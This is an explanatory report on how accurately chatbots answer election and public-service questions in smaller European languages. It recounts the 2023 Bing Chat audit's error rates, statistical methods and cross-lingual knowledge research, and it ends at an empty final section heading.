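# Accuracy of chatbots on elections and public services in smaller European languages

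## What people ask chatbots about voting and public services, and how an answer is produced

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions about elections, benefits and legal rights in most of Europe's languages. The accuracy of their answers can depend on the language of the question. The language gap is the difference between two languages in the share of accurate answers a chatbot gives to the same questions. It mainly affects the smaller European languages, meaning those with few speakers or little text on the web compared with English, German, French or Spanish. These include national languages like Latvian and Hungarian, and regional ones like Welsh and Basque.

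Researchers have tested chatbots on elections since 2023. Companies have replaced the products tested first, so a result from those years means little without its date and model version.

### From question to answer

A Hungarian citizen living in Munich might ask a chatbot, in Hungarian, "How do I register to vote from abroad?" The right answer depends on whether the person still has a registered address in Hungary, which the question doesn't mention. At the 2022 parliamentary election, citizens with no registered address in Hungary could sign up for a postal vote, which counted only towards the party lists. Those who had moved away but kept a Hungarian address had to sign up to vote in person at an embassy or consulate. A good answer gives the rules and deadlines for both groups at the coming election, or asks which group the person is in.

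The chatbot passes the question to a language model, a program that writes the reply one word or word fragment at a time. The model calculates how likely each word or fragment in its vocabulary is to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. In the text the model learned from, Hungarian mostly follows Hungarian, so a Hungarian question makes a Hungarian reply likely, even without a separate step to recognise the language.

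Developers arrive at those probabilities by training the model on a very large body of text, its training data, much of which comes from the web. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the text. Anything the model can reproduce about the rules of the Hungarian postal vote comes from pages that described them, not from rules entered by hand. Those pages may be in Hungarian or in another language, such as English or German, because a model can partly use in one language what it learned in another (cross-lingual transfer).

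The training data end at a cut-off date, so they don't include any deadline the election office announces later. A rule that changed shortly before the cut-off is nearly as much of a problem, because the data may still contain far more pages about the old rule than about the new one.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, a stage called post-training. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It also shapes when the chatbot declines, adds a warning or runs a search. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its GPT-4o model and post-trained it with synthetic data for the search function it added to ChatGPT in 2024, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT search*.

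Whether the chatbot runs a web search makes a large difference to the voter in Munich, because without one the reply rests on the training data alone. Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of a German state, had 2,009 chatbot users put political questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in March and April 2026 for its study *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026). When people chose their own topic, 67% of their opening questions set off a web search. The share was 95% for questions with a word such as "current" or "latest" and 60% for those without. Follow-up questions on the same topic led to a search less than half the time.

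"How do I register to vote from abroad?" contains no such word, and a model could easily treat the answer as background knowledge that doesn't change. The study used a small model from 2025, outside the ChatGPT product and only in German, so the percentages may not hold for the chatbots people use now. Its findings about how users write will probably stay accurate for longer. Most typed a single full question or a few keywords, and only about 6% of opening questions on a freely chosen topic were longer than one sentence. People who write so briefly will rarely mention details such as still having an address in Hungary.

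If a search does run, the search engine seldom receives the user's exact words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. These may be in Hungarian or English, and the language affects which pages come back. Location can matter too. OpenAI's guidance for business and education accounts states that ChatGPT may share an approximate location based on the user's internet address. If a Hungarian voter in Munich asks about an election in Hungary, that location would be in Germany.

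In the next step, retrieval, the chatbot collects passages from the pages it has found and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its reply fragment by fragment, as before, but the passages now influence which fragment is likely to come next. This helps a great deal when the right page is among those found, but the answer can still be wrong. The search may have found a page meant only for postal voters, or one from the last election, and the model can still mix a retrieved passage with older material from its training. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

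A chatbot may also have an election filter, which is software outside the model that recognises questions about elections and blocks the answer, usually replacing it with a stock reply. The filter can act on the question before the model receives it, or on the finished text. Either way, the voter in Munich learns nothing about registration, even if the model would have answered correctly.

### What makes a language smaller

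Languages with more speakers do not always have more text on the web. A common source for measuring web text is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. English accounts for somewhat over 40% of the pages in its recent crawls and German for 5% to 6%. The figures below are rounded, and the shares change slightly with every crawl.

| Language | Speakers | Share of pages in Common Crawl |
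|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | about 13 million | about 0.5% |
| Latvian | about 1.5 million | about 0.1% |
| Estonian | about 1.1 million | about 0.1% |
| Welsh | 538,000 in Wales (2021 census) | about 0.01% |
| Icelandic | under 400,000 | about 0.03% |

Icelandic has fewer speakers than Welsh but roughly three times as much web text. This is probably because Icelandic is the everyday written language of a state, with its own newspapers, ministries and courts, whereas nearly all Welsh speakers also read and write English and do much of their writing in it. For a chatbot, the amount of text is a more direct measure than the number of speakers, since the model learns from web pages and retrieves them. It is still a crude measure, because a language can have plenty of football reports online and very little on housing benefit.

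Even a widely used language may have little text about a small place. German is one of the best-documented languages on the web, but few pages will contain the answer when a German speaker in eastern Belgium asks about elections to the parliament of the country's German-speaking Community.

### Why these questions are hard

Voting and benefit rules vary from place to place, but neighbouring places have rules that look alike. Voters in the United Kingdom must show photo identification at a general election but not when they elect the Scottish Parliament. A model trained on thousands of pages about the general election rule can easily apply it to Scottish Parliament elections by mistake. The think tank Demos tested five AI services before the 2026 Scottish election and reported wrong information about identification among their errors, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges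 Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

The rules also change, sometimes completely. Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, under a new electoral system in May 2026. Chatbots may handle a prominent reform like this more easily because so many people write about it. CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* reports that all the chatbots in a BBC Wales test described the new system accurately. A new income limit for a housing allowance gets no such coverage. It may appear only once, in a table on a ministry's website, while the old figure remains in news articles and advice forums for years. If a chatbot gives the old figure, the reader can't tell from the answer that it is out of date.

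The answer can also depend on the language of the source. An Estonian municipality may well publish the conditions for its home-care support only in Estonian. A chatbot that searches in English will probably miss that page, while one that searches in Estonian has a fair chance of finding it. Asking in the smaller language could therefore, in principle, get the better answer. But if a migrant asks in a language in which the authority publishes nothing, the chatbot has to find the rule in one language and restate it, including its legal terms, in another.

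A statement about benefits can be true in general but wrong for the person asking, because entitlement usually depends on income, residence and family circumstances. This is less of a problem with voting rules. Mistakes on either subject also have more serious consequences than in casual use, since a voter who misses a registration deadline normally cannot correct the error before polling day.

### How many people ask

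Generative AI is widely used in some countries with smaller languages. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* puts the share of people aged 16 to 74 who used it in 2025 at 48% in Denmark, 47% in Estonia and 46% in Finland, compared with 20% in Italy. However, Romania (18%) and Bulgaria (23%) had some of the lowest rates in the EU. Across the EU, 32.7% had used such tools in the previous three months. Use was much higher among young people, at 64% of those aged 16 to 24 and 7% of those aged 65 to 74, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

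CEDMO (2026), a Central European research centre on digital media, surveyed nine countries in November and December 2025 and found a similar pattern for ChatGPT alone. In Slovenia, 76% of respondents had tried it, as had 65% in both Estonia and Hungary and 60% in Finland. The lowest shares were in France (56%) and Germany (57%). The respondents came largely from an online panel, which tends to overstate such figures, and having tried ChatGPT once does not imply regular use. Of those who had used it, 74% had done so to check some piece of information, which is more relevant to this report.

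Britain has the most figures on elections. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had looked up political information with them in the run-up to the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The survey question was about current affairs and political issues in general, but others have misreported the figure, including CARE, which wrote that a third of chatbot users had sought advice on how to vote. When the researchers asked people where they had got their political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots.

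The figures were higher by 2026. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*, a poll of 2,005 British adults for Demos between 30 April and 6 May, found that 20% had used an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about May's local and devolved elections. Demos estimated that this represented more than 10 million people, Local Government Lawyer reported, although 49% of respondents did not trust chatbots on the subject. In *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen found that 20.3% of 2,137 adults got political information from chatbots. They compare this with the 2024 figure of 9% and suggest that use may have more than doubled. But the samples differ, and 93% of theirs had used a chatbot before, so the true rise could be smaller.

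People often ask about more than procedure. In the same survey, the most common political use was checking a claim (35.8%), followed by reading up on an issue (33.5%). Only 12.8% had asked about elections or electoral processes, as the voter in Munich did, and 4.5% had asked for help in choosing whom to vote for. *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, reports a poll of voters in Scotland in the week before the 2026 election, in which 7% had used a chatbot to help them decide and 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election.

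In Sweden, whose language has about ten million speakers, one person in ten had used AI services to write about politics and social issues in the year before the 2026 election, and one in four among first-time voters, according to Svenskarna och internet's *How does the internet influence our political views?*. Their questions ranged from simple facts to how well their own views matched the parties'. In the Netherlands, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that, of 1,220 people who answered before the October 2025 election, 10% thought it likely that they would ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, and 77% thought it unlikely.

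Heavy use of chatbots does not necessarily leave the public misinformed. Luettgau and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 1,147 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. This is evidence against the gloomier predictions, but the participants were British residents and the topics were national controversies on which English text is abundant. Such topics are much easier for a chatbot than a registration deadline in Hungarian.

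The surveys have far less data on benefits and public services. Some of the few relevant figures come from Latvia, where the bank SEB found that 4% of respondents used AI for questions about pensions and 15% for financial matters, compared with 40% for health and wellbeing. Even these figures don't show which language people used, because surveys count people by country, and a Latvian asking about a pension may type the question in Latvian, Russian or English.

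## How an audit turns answers into error rates: Bing Chat in German, French and English

Researchers use audits to measure how often chatbots are right, which surveys of users can't show. In an audit, they put a fixed set of questions to a chatbot, save the replies and check each one against the ground truth (the correct answers, taken mainly from official sources). An early and large example is *Generative AI and elections* (2023) by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European non-profits that investigate algorithms. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023.

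Bing Chat combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft renamed it Copilot late that year and has since replaced the models behind it, so the study's error rates don't describe the current product. The study also doesn't cover smaller languages, only German, French and English. It is still worth following step by step because anyone auditing a chatbot today faces the same choices, and the published counts are detailed enough to check its conclusions about language.

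### Questions and simulated voters

The questions came from a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers and journalists from Swiss and German broadcasters. The team wrote templates in English with gaps for a party, a candidate or a topic. For example, one template was for questions about a party's candidates in each canton (Swiss region), and the team filled the gap with the six main Swiss parties to make six questions. Native speakers who knew the local politics then translated everything. This produced 3,515 prompts in German, French, Italian and English.

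Templates produce the same question in several languages, which is necessary for comparing the answers. But every question was first written in English, and a voter in Geneva might word it differently or want to know something else.

The general questions, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the latest polls showed, were meant to be asked every day. Other questions covered party programmes, individual candidates and current issues. A separate group was about Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy premier, whom the press had linked in August 2023 to an antisemitic leaflet from his school years.

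To imitate local voters, the team sent each prompt from a new browser with no search history, through an internet address in Switzerland or Germany, with the language and region set to match. This method, called a sock-puppet audit, tests the product that the public uses, including its web search. It is also slow and easily disrupted. Microsoft's checks against automated access kept interrupting the collection, and sometimes the page loaded without the chat window.

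The audit used Bing Chat's default setting, "Balanced". The Decoder's *Microsoft "unable or unwilling" to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch* (2023) says this setting mixed Microsoft's own models with GPT-4 and reportedly made more errors than the "Precise" setting, which used only GPT-4. The default was the right choice for an audit of what voters see, but the results don't measure GPT-4's accuracy.

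Between 21 August and 2 October 2023, the team collected 5,759 conversations, each with one question and its answer. *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed description of the data, gives the number as 5,561.

### Choosing and coding the answers

Thirteen people coded 1,374 of these conversations, and how those conversations were chosen affects the comparison between languages. According to Romano and colleagues, the team left out miscellaneous questions, kept questions about political issues only for Switzerland, and removed templates that were vague, duplicated or badly worded. For general questions that were asked repeatedly, the team favoured German and French answers over English ones. As a result, the coders labelled 42% of the German conversations and 37% of the French, but only 13% of the English.

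Romano and colleagues left Italian out of their analysis, saying they had collected few Italian prompts, although their totals show 851 conversations in Italian and 884 in French. The public dataset includes the Italian answers without labels, so the audit has no error rate for Switzerland's third language. It included no prompts in Romansh, the fourth.

A codebook sets out the labels and the conditions for each, so that different coders will treat the same answer in the same way. Here the coder first looked for factual errors, which could be misleading (plausible but wrong) or nonsensical (matching no real event or statistic). One error anywhere made the whole answer count as wrong. If there was none, the coder looked for evasion, which took four forms:

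- a refusal to answer
- a deflection, where the chatbot answered a related question instead
- a disclaimer added to an answer, for example that the information might be incomplete
- a challenge to the question, as when Bing Chat, asked which Swiss politicians were honest, discussed what honesty means in politics.

An answer counted as accurate only if it contained no error and no evasion. This standard is strict for long answers. A list of candidates for every canton can contain many more errors than an election date, and a single wrong name stops the whole list from counting as accurate.

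Of the 420 wrong answers, 326 contained a misleading error and 159 a nonsensical one, so 65 contained both. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the lead candidate of the conservative CDU in Hesse, though he had retired from politics more than a year earlier, a mistake that a reader without local knowledge could easily miss. It also cited the Swiss public broadcaster SRF in 39% of incorrect answers, although SRF's own information was correct.

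The coders had two training sessions and met again after a first round to settle difficult cases. But usually only one person coded each answer, and a second stepped in only when the first couldn't decide, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have agreed. This makes it harder to compare error rates across languages, because each language needed coders who spoke it, and a stricter coder in French would make the chatbot look worse in French. The team had also drawn up the codebook from English answers, so it may fit those best.

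### Error rates in the three languages

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics reported that 31% of the answers were accurate, 39% evasive and 30% wrong. Their counts give 30% accurate and 31% wrong, so the two figures seem to be swapped, which doesn't affect the conclusions. The last column of the table shows the conditional error rate, explained below.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong | Conditional error rate |
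|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 221 (28%) | 279 (35%) | 292 (37%) | 57% |
| French | 323 | 60 (19%) | 187 (58%) | 76 (24%) | 56% |
| English | 259 | 135 (52%) | 72 (28%) | 52 (20%) | 28% |
| All | 1,374 | 416 (30%) | 538 (39%) | 420 (31%) | 50% |

The share of accurate answers in English was 24 percentage points higher than in German and 33 points higher than in French, even though English is not an official language in any of the places tested.

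French and German are harder to rank. French had the lower share of wrong answers, 24% against 37%, but Bing Chat evaded more than half of the French questions, and an evasive answer can't be a wrong one under this codebook. A chatbot that refused every question would have an error rate of zero. The conditional error rate deals with this by leaving evasions out:

conditional error rate = wrong answers ÷ (accurate answers + wrong answers)

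When Bing Chat gave a straight answer, its error rate was 76 ÷ (60 + 76), or 56%, in French and 292 ÷ (221 + 292), or 57%, in German. The rate in English was about half that. French looked better than German on raw errors only because Bing Chat evaded more in French.

The conditional rate can also mislead. If a chatbot evades the hardest questions in one language but attempts them in the other, its error rate will be lower in the first language because the questions it answers there are easier. And a French-speaking voter who gets an accurate answer less than one time in five is badly served even if the conditional rate is low. An audit should therefore publish all three counts, as this one did.

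### Whether the languages faced the same test

The coders had German and English answers about all three elections but French answers only about Switzerland, and Bing Chat did much worse on Switzerland than on the German states. Because the study gives separate counts for each place, the French answers can be subtracted from the Swiss total. This leaves the German and English answers about Switzerland, which can be compared more fairly with the French ones.

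| Election | Language | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | French | 60 | 187 | 76 | 56% |
| Switzerland | German and English | 69 | 195 | 157 | 69% |
| Bavaria and Hesse | German and English | 287 | 156 | 187 | 39% |

On the Swiss questions alone, French answers were accurate slightly more often than German and English answers combined (19% against 16%), and their conditional error rate was 13 points lower. Much of the low overall accuracy in French therefore probably came from the Swiss questions, which concerned hundreds of candidates across many cantons and included the issue questions that the audit team had dropped for Germany. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics interpreted the low French accuracy as a sign that the chatbot struggled with language diversity.

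The English advantage is more robust. If Bing Chat had been equally good in German and English within each place, its conditional error rate in English would have been between 39% and 69%, depending on how many of the English questions were about Switzerland. The actual rate was 28%, so place alone can't explain the advantage. The choice of questions still might, because the coded English sample contained fewer of the general questions that the team had repeated most.

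One of those was "Who will be elected as the new Federal Councillor in Switzerland in 2023?", about a seat in the national government. The Swiss parliament doesn't fill such seats until December, so a correct answer in September had to explain that nobody could name the winner yet. Of the 27 German answers that coders labelled, 11 were accurate, 3 evasive and 13 wrong. A sample with many answers to this question will look worse than one with few.

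A paired test would remove most of this doubt by comparing the two languages question by question, using only questions with coded answers in both. The published percentages pool all the answers in each language, but the dataset records each answer's language, place and template, so anyone can make the paired comparison.

The evasion category raises a different problem because it includes answers with a disclaimer. A complete and correct explanation of postal voting would count as evasive if it ended with advice to check the official website, though many people would call it a good answer. Coders found disclaimers in 173 answers. If all 173 had been otherwise correct and complete, counting them as accurate would raise the accurate share from 30% to 43% and lower the overall conditional error rate from 50% to 42%. The actual changes would be smaller, because some of these answers also contained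 errors. Any comparison with another audit first requires checking how each one classified answers with disclaimers.

### How much a few answers can show

Many reports on chatbots rest on far fewer answers than this one. Suppose a tester asks ten questions and finds three errors. The error rate in the sample is 30%, but chance could have produced the same result from a chatbot that is a good deal better or worse. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that would capture it in about 95 of 100 such tests. One common method is the Wilson interval, in which p is the observed rate, n the number of answers and z equals 1.96:

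(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 3 errors in 10 answers, the interval for the chatbot's error rate runs from about 11% to 60%. With 30 errors in 100 answers it narrows to between 22% and 40%, and with 300 in 1,000 to between 27% and 33%.

The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with few answers. If a tester finds no errors in ten answers, the formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

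The Bing Chat study shows why early counts should be treated with caution. In October 2023, AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co* announced that the chatbot had never correctly named the parties' top candidates in Hesse. The final report counted three correct answers out of 13 (interval 8% to 50%). The announcement also opened with a false answer about the Aiwanger affair, but The Decoder noted that eight of the ten answers on that subject in the interim results were correct and neutral.

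A small sample can still be conclusive if the results are one-sided. In the same interim results, all twelve answers about the parties standing in Switzerland wrongly listed the CVP, which had already merged into a new party, Die Mitte. The interval for the error rate therefore starts at 76%, though only for this question.

Repeating a question is useful because the model's choice of words involves chance. Bing Chat named two outdated candidates when asked on 21 August who was standing in Hesse, gave the right names on 24 August and was wrong again a week later. When Swiss journalists repeated a prompt about corruption allegations against a member of parliament, the chatbot sometimes found nothing and sometimes invented a new scandal, according to Swissinfo's *How artificial intelligence is fabricating scandals on Swiss politicians*.

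But 27 answers to one question carry less information than answers to 27 different questions. The 1,374 coded answers came from 597 prompts and only 55 templates, and three questions produced 216 of the 744 answers about Switzerland. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). The average number of answers in a group is n, and ρ measures how similar answers in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different groups) to 1 (identical).

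The study had about 25 answers per template. If ρ were 0.2, an illustrative value, the design effect would be 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.8. The 1,374 answers would then carry as much information as about 240 independent ones, and the intervals would be 2.4 times as wide. A correction of this size is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on two popular tests, allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves a result. One practical remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their answers, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

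Treating every Bing Chat answer as independent gives conditional error rates of 53% to 61% in German, 47% to 64% in French and 22% to 35% in English. The German rate is 29 points higher than the English rate. Even with standard errors three times as large, the range for that difference would be roughly 6 to 52 points, which excludes zero. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lower error rate in English. The uneven choice of questions is a more serious objection to the comparison.

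### The re-test and Microsoft's reply

Shortly before publishing its first findings in October 2023, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft's German office six of the German prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had already made "significant improvements", that the system now based its answers on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the answers the researchers had cited. It also recommended the "Precise" setting for sensitive subjects, though "Balanced" remained the default.

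In November a researcher ran the six prompts again by hand, at least twice each, along with 14 others that Microsoft hadn't seen. Bing Chat gave correct poll figures for Bavaria in both answers, compared with 3 of 12 before. Two correct answers prove little, because at the old success rate of one in four, two in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 attempts. The elections were also over by then, so there was more settled information on the web for Bing Chat to find.

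Microsoft's repairs seemed to follow the wording of the prompts it had received. Bing Chat described the Aiwanger leaflet correctly when asked the original question, but it answered a different question about him with only a list of news articles. Before the election it had recommended four Telegram channels for election news, three of them extremist or with extremist tendencies. Now it declined to recommend any, answering in English although the question was in German.

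Bing Chat still matched Swiss candidates with the wrong cantons and parties, and it still invented stories in response to two of three prompts about corruption allegations. One of these stories cited AlgorithmWatch's own website as a source.

After the final report appeared in December, a Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company was "continuing to address issues" before the 2024 elections and asked users to apply their "best judgement", according to The Next Web's *How Microsoft's AI chatbot 'hallucinates' election information* (2023). AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again in 2024. In *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, it later credited its research with making Copilot's election safeguards in German substantially more reliable.

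## What a model knows in one language and not in another

Bing Chat searched the web before it answered, so the 2023 audit couldn't separate the effect of the search results from the effect of the model. Researchers isolate the model with closed-book tests, in which it answers from its training alone. The results also matter for chatbots that can search, because they answer many questions without searching.

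### Why a fact may come out in only one language

A model reproduces a fact more reliably if the fact appears often and in varied wordings in its training data. Common Crawl has roughly 400 English pages for every Estonian one. Developers filter such text and often give small languages extra weight, but few publish the resulting shares. Meta reported that all human languages other than English together made up about 8% of the training data for its Llama 3 models (2024). Much of what such a model can answer in Estonian must therefore come from text in other languages.

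Training a model on a more even mix of languages doesn't guarantee better answers. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that models trained mainly on English often match or beat those trained on a more balanced mix. In the Slovene tests reported in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), EuroLLM and Apertus, two European models meant to cover all EU languages, did badly compared with other models of similar size.

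The model also receives text differently depending on the language. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the words and word fragments of the model's vocabulary. Developers build that vocabulary from the most frequent letter sequences in a sample of text, so common English words usually get a token each, while Estonian words are split into several. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran the same texts in each language through six tokenisers. The average was 1.23 tokens per word in English, 1.76 in German, 2.28 in Slovene, 2.78 in Estonian and 3.10 in Maltese.

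Grammar explains part of this. The Estonian word "majas" means "in the house", and a word that carries the meaning of three tends to need more tokens. The tokeniser also matters. Gemma 2's tokeniser splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces, while Qwen3's splits it into nine, several of them single letters.

Splitting words into fragments could make facts harder to recall. The name Ljubljana becomes Ljubljane, Ljubljani or Ljubljano in Slovene, depending on its role in the sentence, and the model has to connect all the fragments with one city. However, there is little direct evidence that this causes many factual errors. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7's tokeniser produces roughly 30% more tokens than those of earlier Claude models. The model still does better on exam questions in their original language than in English, as the results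 below show.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. Several studies that Piratla and colleagues review suggest that these numbers partly converge across languages in the middle layers. The model seems to arrive at an answer there in a form close to English, and the last layers turn it into the language of the question. Recall can fail if the Estonian form of a name doesn't activate what the model learned about the English form, or later, when the model has to produce the answer in Estonian.

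Models have particular trouble with names. When Piratla and colleagues translated questions but left the names in their original form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost through translation. The test included languages with different scripts, such as Hindi and Japanese, so the benefit would probably be smaller between English and Slovene.

### Measuring consistency between two languages

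Comparing accuracy in two languages can hide how much the answers differ. Suppose a tester puts five questions about Estonia to a chatbot in English and in Estonian, with these invented results:

| Question | In English | In Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| How many members does the parliament have? | right | right |
| When did Estonia first hold an election with online voting? | right | right |
| From what age may people vote in local elections? | right | wrong |
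| Which authority decides on the subsistence benefit? | wrong | right |
| May Russian citizens living in Estonia vote in local elections? | wrong | wrong |

The chatbot gets three of five right in each language, so the language gap is zero. Yet a 16-year-old who wants to know about the voting age gets the right answer only in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, use a measure that captures this:

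consistency = questions right in both languages ÷ questions right in at least one

In this example, consistency is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The last question isn't counted because the chatbot failed it in both languages. For *MultiLoKo*, native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about topics of local interest, and translators put them into English. The most consistent models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, reached only 46%.

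In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) measured how well knowledge passes from one language to another. They took Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions about them and translated the questions into the other 11. Their transfer score is the number of questions answered correctly in both languages divided by the number answered correctly in the source language. If Estonian were the source in the example, the score would be 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65%.

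Facts transferred much more easily between languages with the same script. The transfer rate was 100% from German to Indonesian but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. None of the 12 languages tested was a smaller European language, but the pattern probably applies to those too. Facts from English text should therefore transfer more easily to Estonian and Slovene, which share its alphabet, than to Bulgarian and Greek.

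Chance also lowers consistency. A model with a 70% chance of getting each question right, each time it is asked and in either language, would be right in both languages on 49% of questions and in at least one on 91%. Its consistency would be 54%, even though it is equally accurate in both languages. Testers can allow for this by first asking the questions twice in the same language.

### Exam questions in 91 languages

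The broadest recent test, *INCLUDE-2.0*, covers Hungarian (1,386 questions), Lithuanian (682), Basque (588), Estonian (490) and many other languages. To build it, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school, university, professional and licensing exams. GPT-5.5 translated them all into English and sorted them by the kind of knowledge they required. The category closest to what voters and benefit claimants ask covers rules that differ between countries, such as voting ages and civil procedure.

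The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original language, then in English, averaged over all the languages. Guessing would score 25%.

| Kind of question | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere (maths, physics) | 78.7 / 76.0 | 81.1 / 75.5 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 37.5 / 53.8 |
| Rules that differ between countries | 76.2 / 71.6 | 77.7 / 69.7 | 75.9 / 67.7 | 36.9 / 43.6 |
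| Widely documented facts about a place | 86.1 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 38.4 / 57.6 |
| Facts found mainly in local sources | 72.5 / 63.4 | 75.2 / 63.3 | 67.0 / 60.8 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

The three large commercial models did better in the original language in every category, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, did much better in English. Speakers of a small language who switch to English may therefore get better answers from one model and worse answers from another.

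Some of the advantage of the original language may come from poor translations. Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English even on questions whose answers don't depend on the country, such as physics questions. It scored 8.0 points lower on questions about national rules, so only about 2 points of that drop seem specific to local knowledge. The difference is also about 2 points for GPT-5.5, but it is 7 for Claude, which is harder to attribute to translation.

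These averages include dozens of African and Asian languages and may not hold for Europe. Scores for individual languages are hard to compare because each language was tested with different exams. The best score in Galician was 31.7%, compared with 90.5% in Dutch. Galician is very close to Portuguese, so the low score is more likely due to an unusually hard exam or a faulty answer key than to a failure to understand the language.

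### Never learned, out of reach or out of date

If a model fails a question in every language, however often someone asks, it has probably never learned the answer. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% of the questions about facts tied to a place, but 30.9% for Hungary. The Hungarian figure comes from only 94 questions, so its 95% interval is about 22% to 41%. Most of the 23 were open models, many of them small, so the best commercial models may know some of these facts.

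On more than half of those Hungarian questions, the models did clearly worse than guessing. Missing knowledge can't explain that, because a model that knew nothing should still guess right about a quarter of the time. Either the models had learned the same false answer or the answer key was wrong.

Other facts are ones the model has learned but cannot retrieve in the language of the question. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. When asked directly in Bulgarian, the model was right 68.2% of the time. This rose to 73.5% when it reasoned in Bulgarian before answering, and to 79.2% when it translated the question into English, answered it in English and translated the answer back. The model had no outside information, so the additional right answers must have come from what it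 had already learned.

When the researchers had the model reason in 13 languages, at least one attempt was right for 91.7% of the Bulgarian questions. This figure overstates the model's knowledge, since some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses.

Piratla and colleagues offer an explanation of why a fact gets lost between languages. In their model, the same answer usually remains the most likely one, but the model's preference for it is weaker. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i in the source language, its probability in the other language is

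qᵢ = pᵢ^γ ÷ (p₁^γ + p₂^γ + …)

where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a weaker preference. Take a date that the model gives correctly 80% of the time in English, with two wrong dates at 10% each. If γ is 0.5 for Estonian, the probabilities become 59%, 21% and 21%. The right date is still the most likely answer, but an Estonian user now gets a wrong one about two times in five.

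To test whether unsteady recall explains the gap, the researchers collected ten answers to each *ECLeKTic* question in each language and compared the averages. For about 90% of the questions, the averages in the two languages were too close to tell apart, as this explanation predicts. This is encouraging because unsteady recall should be easier to fix than missing knowledge. However, the researchers expect the result to apply only to languages that are well represented in the training data, which may exclude Welsh because it makes up a tiny share of web text.

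A fact can also change after the training data end. Russian citizens with long-term residence in Estonia could vote in local elections until a constitutional amendment in March 2025 took that right away. A model trained on earlier text will probably give the old rule, whether the question is in Estonian, Russian or English. Comparing the answers across languages won't reveal this kind of error, because they agree. A tester has to check them against the current law, and can then ask what the rule was in 2024 to see whether the error comes from outdated training data.

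A later cut-off date only partly helps. Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open models in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* and found that they did better on quiz questions about earlier periods than on questions about recent ones.

All three failures are reasons to give the model a reliable text through retrieval. When Goldman and colleagues supplied the relevant Wikipedia passage, the share of questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in both languages rose from 34.5% to 94.3%.

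### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

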